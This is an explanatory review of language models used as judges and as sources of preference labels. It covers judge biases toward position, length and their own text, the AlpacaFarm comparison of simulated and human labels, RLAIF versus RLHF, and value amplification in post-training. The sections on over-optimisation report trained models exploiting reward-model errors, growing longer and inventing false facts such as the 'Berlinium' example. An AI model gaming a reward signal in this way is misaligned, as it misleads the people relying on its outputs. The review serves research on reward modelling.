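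Agreement is lower on some longer, more open-ended tasks. In *DSArena* (2026), Sun, Huang and colleagues had users submit their own data-analysis tasks and vote between two complete reports without knowing which models had written them. Three models then judged 500 of these pairs. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed with the user's vote on 66.2%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 67.2% and MiMo V2.6 Pro on 66.6%. Each pair had only one human vote, so we can't tell how often two users would have agreed. If users split two to one on every pair, a judge that always chose the more popular report would also match the recorded vote about 67% of the time.

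Sun and colleagues also ranked the 12 competing systems by the users' votes and by each judge's votes on the same pairs. The rank correlation with the human ranking (1 for an identical order, 0 for an unrelated one) was 0.64 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 0.54 for MiMo V2.6 Pro and 0.46 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Some of the mismatch may be due to chance, since each system appeared only about 83 times in the 500 comparisons. But the judges' rank correlations differed by almost 0.2 even though their rates of agreement with users on individual pairs were within one percentage point of each other, so pairwise agreement is a weak guide to whether a judge will rank systems as people do.

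Judges varied more on research plans. For *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), Goel, Hazra and colleagues recruited 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans from a model before and after fine-tuning. Three experts compared the plans for each of 100 research goals. The table shows how often each judge matched the expert majority. Each rate has an uncertainty of 9 to 11 percentage points.

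| Judge | Agreement with expert majority | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 75.3% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0% | 0.08 |
| Majority vote of the three judges | 69.2% | 0.30 |

GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini have almost the same raw agreement with the experts but very different kappas, probably because Gemini favoured the fine-tuned model more often. In the paper's automated comparison on machine-learning goals, Gemini preferred that model's plans 80% of the time and GPT-5-Thinking 62% of the time. The experts preferred them in 70% of their verdicts, so by chance alone Gemini would agree with the experts about 62% of the time and GPT-5-Thinking about 55%.

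The judges matched the experts best on whether a plan met the stated requirements (78–84%) and less well on whether it was clear how to carry it out (50–66%). They were also much stricter, agreeing with 89–98% of the experts' decisions that a plan failed a checklist item but only 22–49% of their decisions that it passed.

Agreement also depends on whether the judge scores each of two answers or chooses between them. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on samples of about 1,000 human-labelled pairs for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, being helpful and being harmless. The table gives the agreement with human labels for three of the ten judges, with scoring first and choosing second.

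| Judge | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76% / 73% | 74% / 74% | 79% / 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% / 73% | 74% / 68% | 82% / 60% |
| Qwen2 72B | 75% / 71% | 73% / 71% | 74% / 67% |

Scoring matched human preferences more often than pairwise choice in every comparison for which He and colleagues report both figures. Part of the reason may be that they ran each pairwise choice in both orders and averaged the agreement. A judge that picks the same position both times is right once and wrong once, which pulls its average towards 50%. This doesn't explain why the gap was so large for harmlessness. Constitutional AI also had a model choose between answers for harmlessness, but its prompt included a written principle, so its rate of agreement with humans could be quite different.

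These studies suggest that agreement is higher when one answer is clearly better and when the criterion is objective. It also seems to depend on the raters' expertise and attention. The experts who compared research plans had 45 minutes for each comparison and could look for flaws in the method. Sun and colleagues suggest that users reading a report on their own problem often want to find the main results quickly. A judge that agrees well with one of these groups might not agree with the other.

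### Position, length and familiar text

Later judges have the position bias that Lee and colleagues found in PaLM 2, and many of their verdicts change when the answers swap places. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested 1,120 pairs and found inconsistent verdicts in 25% of them with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% with Qwen3 4B and 76% with Llama 3 8B. Norman and colleagues found that the share of wins for the answer in the favoured position ranged from 50.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is almost neutral, to 69.2% with Qwen3 8B. Newer models aren't always less biased, since the figure was 58.3% for GPT-5.4 and 54.5% for GPT-4o.

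The same judge can have a small position bias on one task and a large one on another. Norman and colleagues found that the favoured position won 54.1% of the time when Claude Haiku 4.5 judged MT-Bench. On SummEval, a set of summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 pairs in which the order affected the same model's verdict. The model chose whichever summary was shown second in both orders for 794 of these pairs, and whichever was shown first for one.

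The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that position bias is strongest when the answers are close in quality. People are also likely to disagree on these pairs. Averaging over both orders of the answers, as Lee and colleagues did, corrects much of the bias.

Swapping the order of the answers does not correct a judge's preference for longer ones. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers with numbered lists and padded each with a reworded copy of its own list. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. In 2026, Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between difference in length and verdict for all 21 judges. They warn that they used only one prompt and one measure of length bias. The correlation is also surprisingly low, because if better answers tend to be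 longer, even an unbiased judge's verdicts should correlate with length.

A small bias in the labels can still have a large effect, since reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whatever raises its score. In early experiments by Goel and colleagues, plans became much longer when a language model graded them during training. They attribute this partly to the checklist, since a longer plan can cover more items, and partly to judge models' general preference for length. They therefore penalised plans of more than 750 words.

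Judges may also favour their own writing. In Zheng and colleagues' study, GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than human raters did, and the early Claude gave its own a 25% higher one. GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself, and the researchers thought their data were too limited to establish the effect. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, cite later work that links the preference to how familiar a text is to the judge, as well as to which family of models wrote it. In their own test, five judges scored two small models that coached dental hygiene students, and none met the criterion for favouring its own family. If familiarity is the cause, using another company's model as the judge might not remove the bias, because the same text could be familiar to both models.

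### Style and substance

DSArena compares what people and judges reward in more detail. When two reports had different numbers of figures, users chose the one with more figures 69.7% of the time, against an average of 56.7% for the three judges. Users also chose the report with more pages more often than the judges did (68.9% against 57.6%). The judges more often chose the analysis with more tool calls, meaning requests by the system to run code or inspect data (67.9% against 60.6% for users). The judges' written explanations emphasised validation, consistent numbers and whether the statistics supported the conclusions. Random variation between users therefore doesn't explain all of the disagreement.

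Users and judges disagreed most clearly on 37 pairs in which one report had better charts and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report 40.5% of the time, while the judges did so between 67.6% and 78.4% of the time. Because the same three judges had decided which report was more correct, the result shows only that they gave more weight than users did to what they regarded as correctness, not that they were right about it.

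Judges can be wrong about substance too. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on pairs of answers to 10 mathematics questions, in both orders, and it accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of the 20 verdicts. In one example, GPT-4 could solve the problem when asked separately but judged wrongly after reading the given answers. Asking it to solve each problem first reduced the failures to 6, and adding that solution to the prompt as a reference answer reduced them to 3. Reward models tend to give higher scores to confident wording, a matter of style that can also conflict with correctness.

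### Noise and bias

An agreement rate doesn't measure what kind of mistakes a judge makes. Suppose that people always prefer the more accurate of two answers, and that the more accurate answer is also the longer one in 65% of pairs. A "random-error judge" picks the accurate answer 65% of the time regardless of length. A "length judge" always picks the longer answer. Both agree with people 65% of the time, but they make their mistakes on different kinds of pairs, as the table shows for 2,000 pairs.

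| Type of pair | Number of pairs | Random-error judge is right | Length judge is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answer is longer | 1,300 | 845 | 1,300 |
| Accurate answer is shorter | 700 | 455 | 0 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,300 | 1,300 |

In the random-error judge's labels, accurate answers win 65% of the time whether they are long or short. A reward model that can recognise accuracy will therefore learn to reward accuracy and not length. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, it will score the accurate answer $\ln(0.65/0.35)$, or about 0.62 points, higher than the inaccurate one, so it will rank all 2,000 pairs correctly even though 700 of the labels were wrong. A reward model trained on the length judge's labels learns to reward length, so it ranks 700 pairs wrongly. A language model trained against it would learn to write longer answers whether or not they were more accurate.

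Collecting more labels helps only when the judge's errors are random. If the random-error judge labels one pair 11 times, with independent errors, the majority label is right 85% of the time, rising to 99.9% with 101 labels. The length judge gives the same verdict every time, so its majority label is still right for only 65% of pairs. Having it label new pairs doesn't help either, because that gives the reward model more evidence that longer answers win.

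Language models used as judges make both random and systematic errors, and a judge that gives the same verdict every time may still be biased. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B score 300 answers three times each. Llama repeated its score exactly for 97% of answers and Qwen for 92%, but their correlations with the average human score were only 0.28 and 0.34. Both scored too generously, Llama by an average of 23 points out of 100. Disagreement among the nine human raters can't explain this, because their scores had an average correlation of 0.97 with each other. Both models are small and older. Norman and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen3 8B, which repeated its verdicts almost perfectly but had the largest position bias of the 21 judges they tested.

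Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. DeShong and colleagues cite a study in which a panel of small judges from different families tracked human ratings better than one large judge. They also point out that judges can agree because they share a bias. On research plans, the majority vote of three judges matched the experts less often than GPT-5-Thinking alone, although the difference was within the margin of error.

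### Biases in human labels

Human raters are biased too. Zheng and colleagues note that people show position bias, and Tiwari cites earlier work that found systematic biases in both people and language models. In DSArena, reports with more figures were more likely to win users' votes even after Sun and colleagues adjusted for the competing models and eight other features. In Zheng and colleagues' study, people who saw a GPT-4 verdict that contradicted their own considered it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. They may have overlooked something the first time, or GPT-4's explanation may simply have been persuasive.

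A disagreement between the judge and human users is therefore not always the judge's mistake. If a developer wants reliable data analysis, a judge that gives more weight to statistics and less to charts than a typical user does could provide better feedback, even though it would imitate that user less closely.

The number of raters also matters. A team of 40 people labelled InstructGPT's data, so their individual biases could partly cancel out, though any bias they shared would remain. GPT-4 gave all of UltraFeedback's scores, so its biases could affect every pair.

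## What happened when one base model was trained on simulated and on human preferences?

An agreement rate measures how often a judge model and a person choose the same answer, but not what another model learns from the judge's labels. A direct test is to train the same base model separately on the judge's labels and on human labels, then have people rate the results. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) did this in *AlpacaFarm* with LLaMA 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta.

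Nobody can now repeat the simulation with the original judges through OpenAI's public service. OpenAI announced in *GPT-4 API general availability* that in January 2024 it would withdraw text-davinci-003, one of the judge models. Its *Deprecations* page lists March 2026 as the end date for the version of GPT-4 that the study evaluated. The design is still informative because it changes the labels while keeping the base model, instructions and answer pairs the same.

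### The answers and the people who judged them

The researchers took their instructions from Alpaca, an earlier Stanford project with 52,000 instructions and example answers. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 10,000 of the examples to produce the SFT model, the starting point for all the preference training. The SFT model then wrote two answers to each of another 10,000 instructions to form the preference pairs. The researchers used a further 20,000 instructions as prompts for PPO and 2,000 to choose settings.

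The human labels came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and cost about 30 cents each. Of 34 applicants, the researchers selected the 16 who agreed with the researchers' own choices more than 70% of the time on a 25-question test. They later dropped one worker who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time, which is what guessing would produce. The number of workers is given as 13 in the paper's limitations section, without explanation. Dropping a worker for disagreeing with GPT-4 slightly raises the remaining workers' agreement with it, so the human labels aren't a completely independent standard.

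The researchers measured a model's quality by comparing its answers with those of text-davinci-003 on 805 instructions from five public test sets. Crowdworkers and simulated annotators separately chose the better answers, which gave each model a human and a simulated win rate. Simulated win rates on these instructions correlated closely with those on 200 real requests from users of a public Alpaca demo ($r^2 = 0.97$).

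### The simulated annotators

The simulation used 13 annotators, each a combination of an OpenAI model and a prompt. Five ran on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on text-davinci-003. The prompts differed in format, in the number of solved examples and in how many pairs the model judged at once. One GPT-4 prompt told the model to prefer long answers, and another told it to prefer short ones. The program shuffled the order of the answers and sampled the verdicts at random, so the same annotator could give different verdicts on the same pair.

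For the training labels, the program also flipped 25% of the verdicts. If $p$ is the probability that the pool of annotators chooses answer A, the probability after flipping is

$$0.75\,p + 0.25\,(1 - p) = 0.25 + 0.5\,p$$

A 90% preference for A becomes 70%, and a 60% preference becomes 55%. The more popular answer stays ahead, but its margin over 50% halves. The researchers left out the flips when evaluating with the pool because uniform noise doesn't change which model ranks higher.

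The researchers also made a second set of simulated labels using one GPT-4 prompt and no random sampling. This setup is much closer to the single-model judges most developers use.

The single judge agrees with the human majority about as often as a person does, but people contradict each other far more than GPT-4 contradicts itself. One of the GPT-4 prompts matched the human majority 68% of the time, compared with 66% for a left-out person and 65% for the pool without flips. Variance, the measure of contradiction here, is the rate at which one label differs from the majority of three others from the same source.

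The third column of the table shows the split of opinion that would produce each variance if every pair were equally difficult. The last column gives the score gap that corresponds to this split under the Bradley–Terry formula.

| Source of labels | Variance | Equivalent split | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.35 | 73 to 27 | 1.0 |
| Pool of 13, no flips | 0.26 | 80 to 20 | 1.4 |
| Pool of 13, 25% flipped | 0.43 | 65 to 35 | 0.6 |
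| Single GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | 92 to 8 | 2.4 |

The pool is more consistent than people until the flips are added, which make it less consistent. The noisy pool still roughly matches the amount of human disagreement, but the flips affect easy and difficult pairs equally, whereas people probably disagree mostly about close calls.

Reward models trained on more consistent labels can produce more widely spaced scores. This spacing later affects confidence, and it also affects PPO, because a given KL penalty restrains training more when differences in reward are small. The two PPO runs differed in this penalty as well as in their labels. The researchers chose a coefficient of 0.02 for human labels and 0.002 for the noisy pool, and they attribute the difference partly to the scale of the rewards.

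### Win rates at each stage

Besides PPO, the researchers tested several simpler ways of learning from the pairs. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ answers from the unchanged SFT model and returns the one with the highest reward score. Expert iteration fine-tunes the model on answers chosen this way. Binary FeedME uses no reward model and fine-tunes on the preferred answer from each pair.

The table gives win rates against text-davinci-003, with standard errors mostly between 1.4 and 1.8 points. For the four methods that use preferences, the first column uses noisy-pool labels and simulated evaluation, and the second uses human labels and human evaluation.

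| Model or method | Simulated win rate | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0% | 69.8% |
| ChatGPT | 61.4% | 52.9% |
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-$n$ sampling | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Supervised tuning, 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Supervised tuning, 10,000 examples | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| text-davinci-001 | 24.4% | 32.5% |
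| LLaMA 7B, base model | 11.3% | 6.5% |

Supervised tuning accounts for most of the improvement. It raised the human win rate by 38 points, from 6.5% to 44.3%, and PPO on human labels added 11 more. In the simulation, supervised tuning added 25 points and PPO added 10. A different kind of judge measured each PPO gain, so their similar size doesn't show that the two kinds of labels trained equally good models.

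The simulator's main purpose was to predict which training methods would work best with human labels. Dubois and colleagues report a Spearman rank correlation of 0.98 between the two columns. For $n$ systems, this is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a system's two ranks. The columns agree except for two pairs of neighbours that swap places. Each swap changes two ranks by one, so the sum is 4, and with ten systems $\rho = 1 - 24/990 = 0.98$.

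Four of the ten, however, are existing models that nobody retrained for the comparison. They include GPT-4 and the untuned base model, which any reasonable judge would put at the top and bottom. For the six models that the researchers trained, the two rankings differ by one swap and the correlation is 0.94. Only four of those six used preferences, and they came out in the same order in both columns, which would happen by chance one time in 24.

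The researchers dropped two other methods after poor results in the simulation and never tried them with human labels, so they couldn't tell whether either would have worked well.

People and simulated annotators ranked two pairs of models in opposite orders. People gave the model tuned on 10,000 supervised examples a higher win rate than the one tuned on 52,000 (44.3% against 40.7%), while the simulated annotators gave it a lower one (36.7% against 39.2%). People also put PPO slightly ahead of ChatGPT (55.1% against 52.9%), while the simulated annotators put ChatGPT far ahead (61.4% against 46.8%). Dubois and colleagues don't consider either mismatch a major error. The human differences are small enough to be due to chance, and it would be surprising if a tuned 7-billion-parameter LLaMA were really better than ChatGPT. ChatGPT was also at a disadvantage because its prompt limited it to 1,000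 characters, and both people and simulated annotators liked longer answers.

Chance can't explain the 15-point lead that the simulated annotators gave ChatGPT, though. They also rated GPT-4 nine points higher than people did. Nine of the 13 annotators ran on one of these two models, and the researchers found that annotators favoured text from their own model, which may account for part of the gap. The simulated annotators may also have noticed mistakes by the LLaMA models that the crowdworkers missed.

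### Longer answers

Preference training made the answers much longer. When asked for the five most common causes of stress, the SFT model named five in one sentence. After PPO, the model gave a numbered list with an explanation of each cause. The table shows the average answer length in characters where the researchers reported it.

| Method | Human labels | Noisy-pool labels |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model, before preference training | 278 | 278 |
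| Best of 4 | 479 | 483 |
| Best of 16 | 565 | 571 |
| Best of 128 | 680 | 705 |
| PPO, 20 steps | | 638 |
| PPO, 40 steps | 683 | |
| PPO, 80 steps | 624 | 863 |
| PPO, 200 steps | 496 | |

The paper's main text gives the answer length after PPO as "637 tokens" but reports the other methods' lengths in characters. "Tokens" must be a slip, because the researchers capped answers at 300 tokens and their appendix lists 637.7 characters for PPO after 20 steps on simulated labels.

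The best-of-$n$ rows give the cleanest comparison of the labels because the same model writes all the answers. The two reward models selected answers of almost the same length, so they seem to have learned a similar preference for length. This fits the labels, in which people chose the longer answer 62% of the time and the simulated annotators 64%. Both also favoured answers with lists, people 69% of the time and the simulated annotators 63%.

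A longer answer may be better because it contains more useful detail, but the detail can be false. When asked who made Berlin, the SFT model replied that the German people did. After PPO on human labels, the model wrote a short history of the city that described Otto von Bismarck as a mayor. After PPO on the noisy pool, it named two invented tribes as the earliest inhabitants and claimed that the Romans renamed the city "Berlinium". Both answers look more informative than the SFT model's, and both contain more false claims. On the project's web page, Dubois and colleagues say they don't know how much of the improvement in win rate came from style rather than factuality or correctness.

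### Over-optimisation

PPO ran for 390 steps, but the models usually performed best after 40 to 80. With human labels, the human win rate at first rose with the reward score, then fell as the score kept rising, which is over-optimisation. The noisy pool produced the same pattern in simulated win rates.

With labels from the single GPT-4 judge, the win rate kept rising even under the strongest optimisation tested. In their conference slides, Dubois and colleagues slightly more cautiously describe "little to no" overfitting.

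They suggest this happens because inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model. Random errors average out only when there are enough labels, and 10,000 pairs may contain very few examples of any particular detail. Suppose people dislike an odd phrase that distinguishes the two answers in only 11 pairs. At an error rate of 35%, there is a 15% chance that most of those 11 labels will favour the phrase, compared with about 0.03% at an error rate of 10%. A reward model can learn thousands of such details, so noisy labels leave it with many mistakes for PPO to exploit.

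The researchers tested this by training four reward models on different simulated labels and using them for best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 1,024 answers:

| Labels | Win rate as $n$ increased |
|---|---|
| Single GPT-4 prompt | Kept rising |
| Single GPT-4 prompt, 25% flipped | Rose, then fell |
| Pool of 13 | Kept rising |
| Pool of 13, 25% flipped | Rose, then fell |

The random flips therefore caused most of the over-optimisation, and using 13 annotators instead of one made much less difference. More flipping generally produced more over-optimisation. The researchers tried rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and chose 25% because it was the lowest that produced over-optimisation. The simulator thus reproduced over-optimisation partly because it was tuned to do so, which is weaker evidence of realism than an unplanned match would have been.

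Another reason to be careful with the single-judge result is that GPT-4 supplied both the training labels and the evaluation verdicts. A steadily rising win rate shows that the reward model continued to track GPT-4's preferences, but people might have started to dislike the answers well before the end.

The missing downturn in the single-judge simulation is misleading for research on training methods. In that simulation, choosing the best of 1,024 answers did much better than PPO, but PPO did better with human labels. Anyone relying on the simulation would have picked the wrong method and concluded that longer training was safe.

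### The verdict of human raters

The researchers then tested whether people would like the responses of a model whose preference training used only simulated labels. They took the best PPO model trained on labels from the noisy pool, after 40 steps, and a similar one trained on labels from the single GPT-4 judge, after 30 steps. The crowdworkers compared both models' responses with those of text-davinci-003.

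| Model | Human win rate |
|---|---|
| SFT model | 44% |
| PPO on noisy-pool labels | 43% |
| PPO on single GPT-4 labels | 50% |
| Best of 16, using human labels | 51% |
| PPO on human labels | 55% |

Training on the noisy pool brought no measurable improvement, although PPO with the same labels had gained ten points when the simulated annotators judged it. Training on labels from the single GPT-4 judge produced about half the gain of training on human labels. The five-point difference between these two PPO models is about twice its standard error, so human labels were probably better, but how much better is uncertain.

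A later paper on another training method, *Some things are more CRINGE than others* (2023), reports a win rate of 48.5% for the original PPO model trained on human labels, with a language model as the judge. That is close to the 46.8% that the simulated annotators gave PPO on the noisy pool. The language-model setups in the two papers may differ slightly, but neither result suggests a large difference between the models, whereas human evaluators put them 12 points apart. A study that used only language models for evaluation would probably have missed most of the benefit of human labels here.

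These results also suggest that people judged answers on more than length, and that the human labels taught the model more than to write longer answers. PPO on the noisy pool produced answers averaging 638 characters after 20 steps and 863 after 80, so the 40-step model's answers were probably about as long as those of the model trained on human labels, which averaged 683. People still preferred the 40-step model's answers no more often than the SFT model's much shorter ones.

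Dubois and colleagues see a trade-off between faithful simulation and good training. The inconsistency that makes a simulator realistic also makes its labels less informative. Flipping 25% of the labels halves the margin by which the better answer leads. Random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting the same preference equally reliably takes at least four times as many labels.

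A researcher who wants to compare training methods before paying for human labels therefore has good reason to use the noisy pool, but a developer who plans to release the trained model without collecting human labels is better off with the consistent judge. However, the experiment doesn't show how much of the seven-point difference between the two was due to the flips, because the noisy pool also included annotators based on ChatGPT and text-davinci-003, which were weaker judges than GPT-4.

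### How far the result extends

Later work with the same data found much smaller effects on a stronger model, which evidently had little left to learn from either the human or the GPT-4 labels. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, used DPO to train Tülu 2 13B, an assistant based on Llama 2, on several preference datasets. Its average across six groups of benchmarks was 56.8 before preference training, 56.2 after training on AlpacaFarm's human labels and 56.9 after training on its GPT-4 labels. The GPT-4 set was twice as large, so even this small difference can't be attributed solely to the source of the labels. On instruction-following, the category most similar to AlpacaFarm's own test, the scores were 44.2, 44.5 and 46.3 respectively.

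The original comparison was also narrow, using one small base model and fairly simple requests, each with a single reply. The judges were much stronger than the model being trained, which isn't possible for a developer whose own model is already among the best. All the human results depend on at most 16 crowdworkers, selected partly for sharing the researchers' preferences. A different group, such as experts checking facts, might have rewarded other qualities.

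Dubois and colleagues report win rates, rewards and answer lengths, but they didn't measure calibration before or after training. Their experiment therefore can't show whether human or simulated labels harm calibration more. They released the trained models and the preference data, so other researchers could ask the SFT model and its PPO versions the same factual questions and compare their confidence.

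## Do models trained on AI feedback match those trained on human feedback?

In AlpacaFarm, training on labels from a single GPT-4 judge produced about half the gain of training on human labels. Lee and colleagues ran a similar comparison with Google's PaLM 2 models and found that AI labels did as well as human ones on two tasks and better on a third. Later work found that training a model on a stronger model's answers can have a similar effect, which raises doubts about how much of this gain requires feedback.

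### Three tasks with both kinds of labels

Lee and colleagues used three tasks that already had human labels: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. OpenAI's dataset contains 92,000 comparisons of summaries, and Anthropic's has more than 40,000 training examples for each kind of dialogue. PaLM 2 Large labelled the same pairs. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on each set of labels, then used each reward model to train a language model with REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO. The reward models and language models were all versions of PaLM 2 Extra-Small, which is much smaller than the model that produced the AI labels.

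Human evaluators then ranked the models' answers. Each row of the table gives the first model's win rate and an estimate of what it would be if both models' answers were equally long.

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, equal length | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF against SFT | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF against SFT | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
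| RLAIF against RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

Before correcting for summary length, the differences between RLAIF and RLHF are not statistically significant. Both kinds of training lengthened the summaries, from an average of 132 characters to 164 with AI labels and 161 with human labels. Correcting for length removes more than half of each model's lead over supervised fine-tuning but hardly changes the comparison between RLAIF and RLHF.

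For harmless dialogue, the evaluators rated each response separately because many were equally safe. They judged 64% of the SFT model's responses harmless, 76% of the RLHF model's and 88% of the RLAIF model's. The human labels may have been less consistent on this task, since a reward model trained on them predicted 72% of held-out human choices, compared with 79% for summaries. If so, an AI labeller that applied the criterion more consistently could have provided better training feedback, though the experiment doesn't test this.

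Reward models trained on human labels predicted held-out human choices better than those trained on AI labels on all three tasks. The difference was largest for helpful dialogue (76% against 68%), but the two final models did equally well on that task. The held-out choices came from the same datasets as the human training labels, so part of this advantage may reflect the habits of those particular raters. AlpacaFarm used one small pool of crowdworkers for both labelling and evaluation, which may have favoured its human labels.

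Models with equal win rates can still behave differently. Lee and colleagues noticed that the RLHF model sometimes invented plausible details, such as an author's age, where the RLAIF model did not. The RLAIF model's summaries were sometimes less fluent, with run-on sentences. A blind rating of 70 examples found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence, but 70 is too few to rule one out. The researchers also used a language model's verdicts to help choose which version of each trained model went to the evaluators, so the comparison isn't purely between human and AI feedback.

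### When the judge is no stronger than the model

Lee and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the judge, the same size as the model in training. This judge agreed with 62.7% of human choices, compared with 78.0% for PaLM 2 Large. Even so, evaluators preferred the resulting model to the SFT model in 68% of comparisons. For summaries of equal length, the estimate was 59%, the same as with the large judge.

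Averaging over the two response orders moves the labels affected by the small judge's strong position bias towards 50–50. The bias may therefore have weakened the training signal without pushing the reward model towards the wrong preferences.

When the same small judge scored responses directly, without a reward model, the win rate over the SFT model rose to 74%, or 65% at equal length. Direct scoring also worked in helpful dialogue, where the judge and the starting model were identical, so at least some of the gain from AI feedback doesn't depend on a stronger judge.

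### Feedback or better examples?

Most open recipes of the time, however, involved a stronger model. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that popular datasets for supervised tuning contained answers from GPT-3.5, while the preference labels came from GPT-4. A model trained on the answers and then the labels improves at the second stage, but perhaps only because the first stage used a weaker teacher.

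The test used about 46,000 instructions from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, to train several open base models in different ways. In the feedback method, a base model first learned from GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the instructions. For each remaining instruction, GPT-4 compared an answer from GPT-3.5 with one from the tuned model, and these preferences were used to train the tuned model further with DPO. The alternative was supervised tuning alone, on GPT-4's answers to all the instructions. GPT-4 also evaluated each model by comparing its answers with those of text-davinci-003.

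For every base model except Llama 7B, feedback from GPT-4 raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points over supervised tuning on GPT-3.5's answers. But supervised tuning on GPT-4's answers did as well or better in every case. For Mistral 7B, DPO added 14.4 points and PPO at most 3.4, while supervised tuning on GPT-4's answers added about 20. The PPO figure may be low because the researchers had little computing power for it. Results were similar when Claude was both teacher and judge.

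When GPT-4 both wrote the training examples and judged the answers, the supervised stage produced a much better model than it had with a weaker teacher. The feedback stage then added little or nothing beyond what supervised tuning on all of GPT-4's answers achieved. AI feedback therefore helped in these experiments mainly when the judge was stronger than the model that had written the examples.

The KL-penalised objective helps to explain why imitation can do better. For a given reward score $r$, the best possible model is

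$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

so training can only multiply the probabilities that the starting model already gives. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and an excellent answer scores half a point more than a typical one. Training makes it $e^5$, or about 148, times as probable relative to the typical answer. If the starting model would write it once in a million attempts, the trained model still writes it only about once in 7,000. A smaller $\beta$ would raise it further, but it would also magnify the reward model's mistakes. Supervised tuning on a strong model's answers has no such limit, because the good answers are in the data.

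Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem with 100 possible answers, in which the teacher's answers centre on the 80th percentile of quality and the student's on the 40th. Imitating the teacher gives better answers on average than preference training on the student's own answers. The toy problem only loosely matches their main experiments, because one answer in every pair there came from the teacher. In those experiments, the base model seems to have mattered more than which model's answers were paired with the teacher's. Llama 7B reached a win rate of 45.0% with pairs containing its own answers and 47.6% with pairs containing Mistral 7B's, whereas Mistral reached 71.1% with its own and 68.5% with Llama's.

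Using GPT-4 both to provide the training feedback and to evaluate the results should favour the feedback recipe, which trains directly on GPT-4's preferences. It could also favour imitation, because GPT-4 may rate text that resembles its own more highly. No people rated the answers, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

### How both results can hold

Lee and colleagues changed the source of the labels and kept the supervised examples the same, while Sharma and colleagues changed the examples. AI labels can therefore be as good as human labels even if better examples would have made both kinds of label less useful.

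Lee and colleagues' summary experiment meets the condition under which Sharma and colleagues found a large gain. The supervised examples were the reference summaries in the Reddit dataset. Evaluators preferred the RLAIF model's summaries to the reference summaries in 79% of comparisons and the RLHF model's in 80%, so either kind of feedback had plenty of room to improve on the examples. The experiment did not test fine-tuning PaLM 2 Extra-Small on summaries written by PaLM 2 Large, which might have matched both models without any preference labels.

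Imitation also stops working once the student model matches its teacher. For example, Qwen3 32B's answers helped Olmo 3 only when they were used in preference pairs. The developer of the world's strongest model has no better model to imitate.

Sharma and colleagues don't extend their conclusion to human feedback. People find good answers easier to recognise than to write, so human preferences can contain information that human examples lack. For a strong language model, writing a good answer is no harder than recognising one. Judging can even take more computation than answering, because the model has to read two answers first.

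### Values and the order of training

Win rates combine all the changes in a model's behaviour into one number. To find out which training stage produces a particular behaviour, researchers have to control the data at each stage. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this for opinions on contested questions, using the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans.

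The study kept only questions on which the majorities of two groups disagreed, such as Democrats and Republicans, and treated each group's majority answer as that group's opinion. The training data mixed the two groups' answers in proportions from 0% to 100%. A language model reworded the questions, but the answers came from people. Nobody compared two model answers, so these aren't ordinary preference labels.

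Three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters went through supervised tuning, followed in some runs by DPO, by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), or by both. GRPO is a later reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several answers to one prompt, and each answer's reward $r_i$ counts only relative to the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s_r}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $s_r$ is its standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If four of eight answers earn a reward of 1 and the other four earn 0, $A_i$ is 1 for the first four and −1 for the rest. If all eight choose the same option, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

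All the training paths amplified the imbalance in the data. For example, if 70% of the examples gave the Democratic answer, the model gave it on more than 70% of the questions. Amplification was strongest after supervised tuning alone or when DPO came last, and weakest when GRPO came last. Letting the model reason before answering greatly reduced the amplification.

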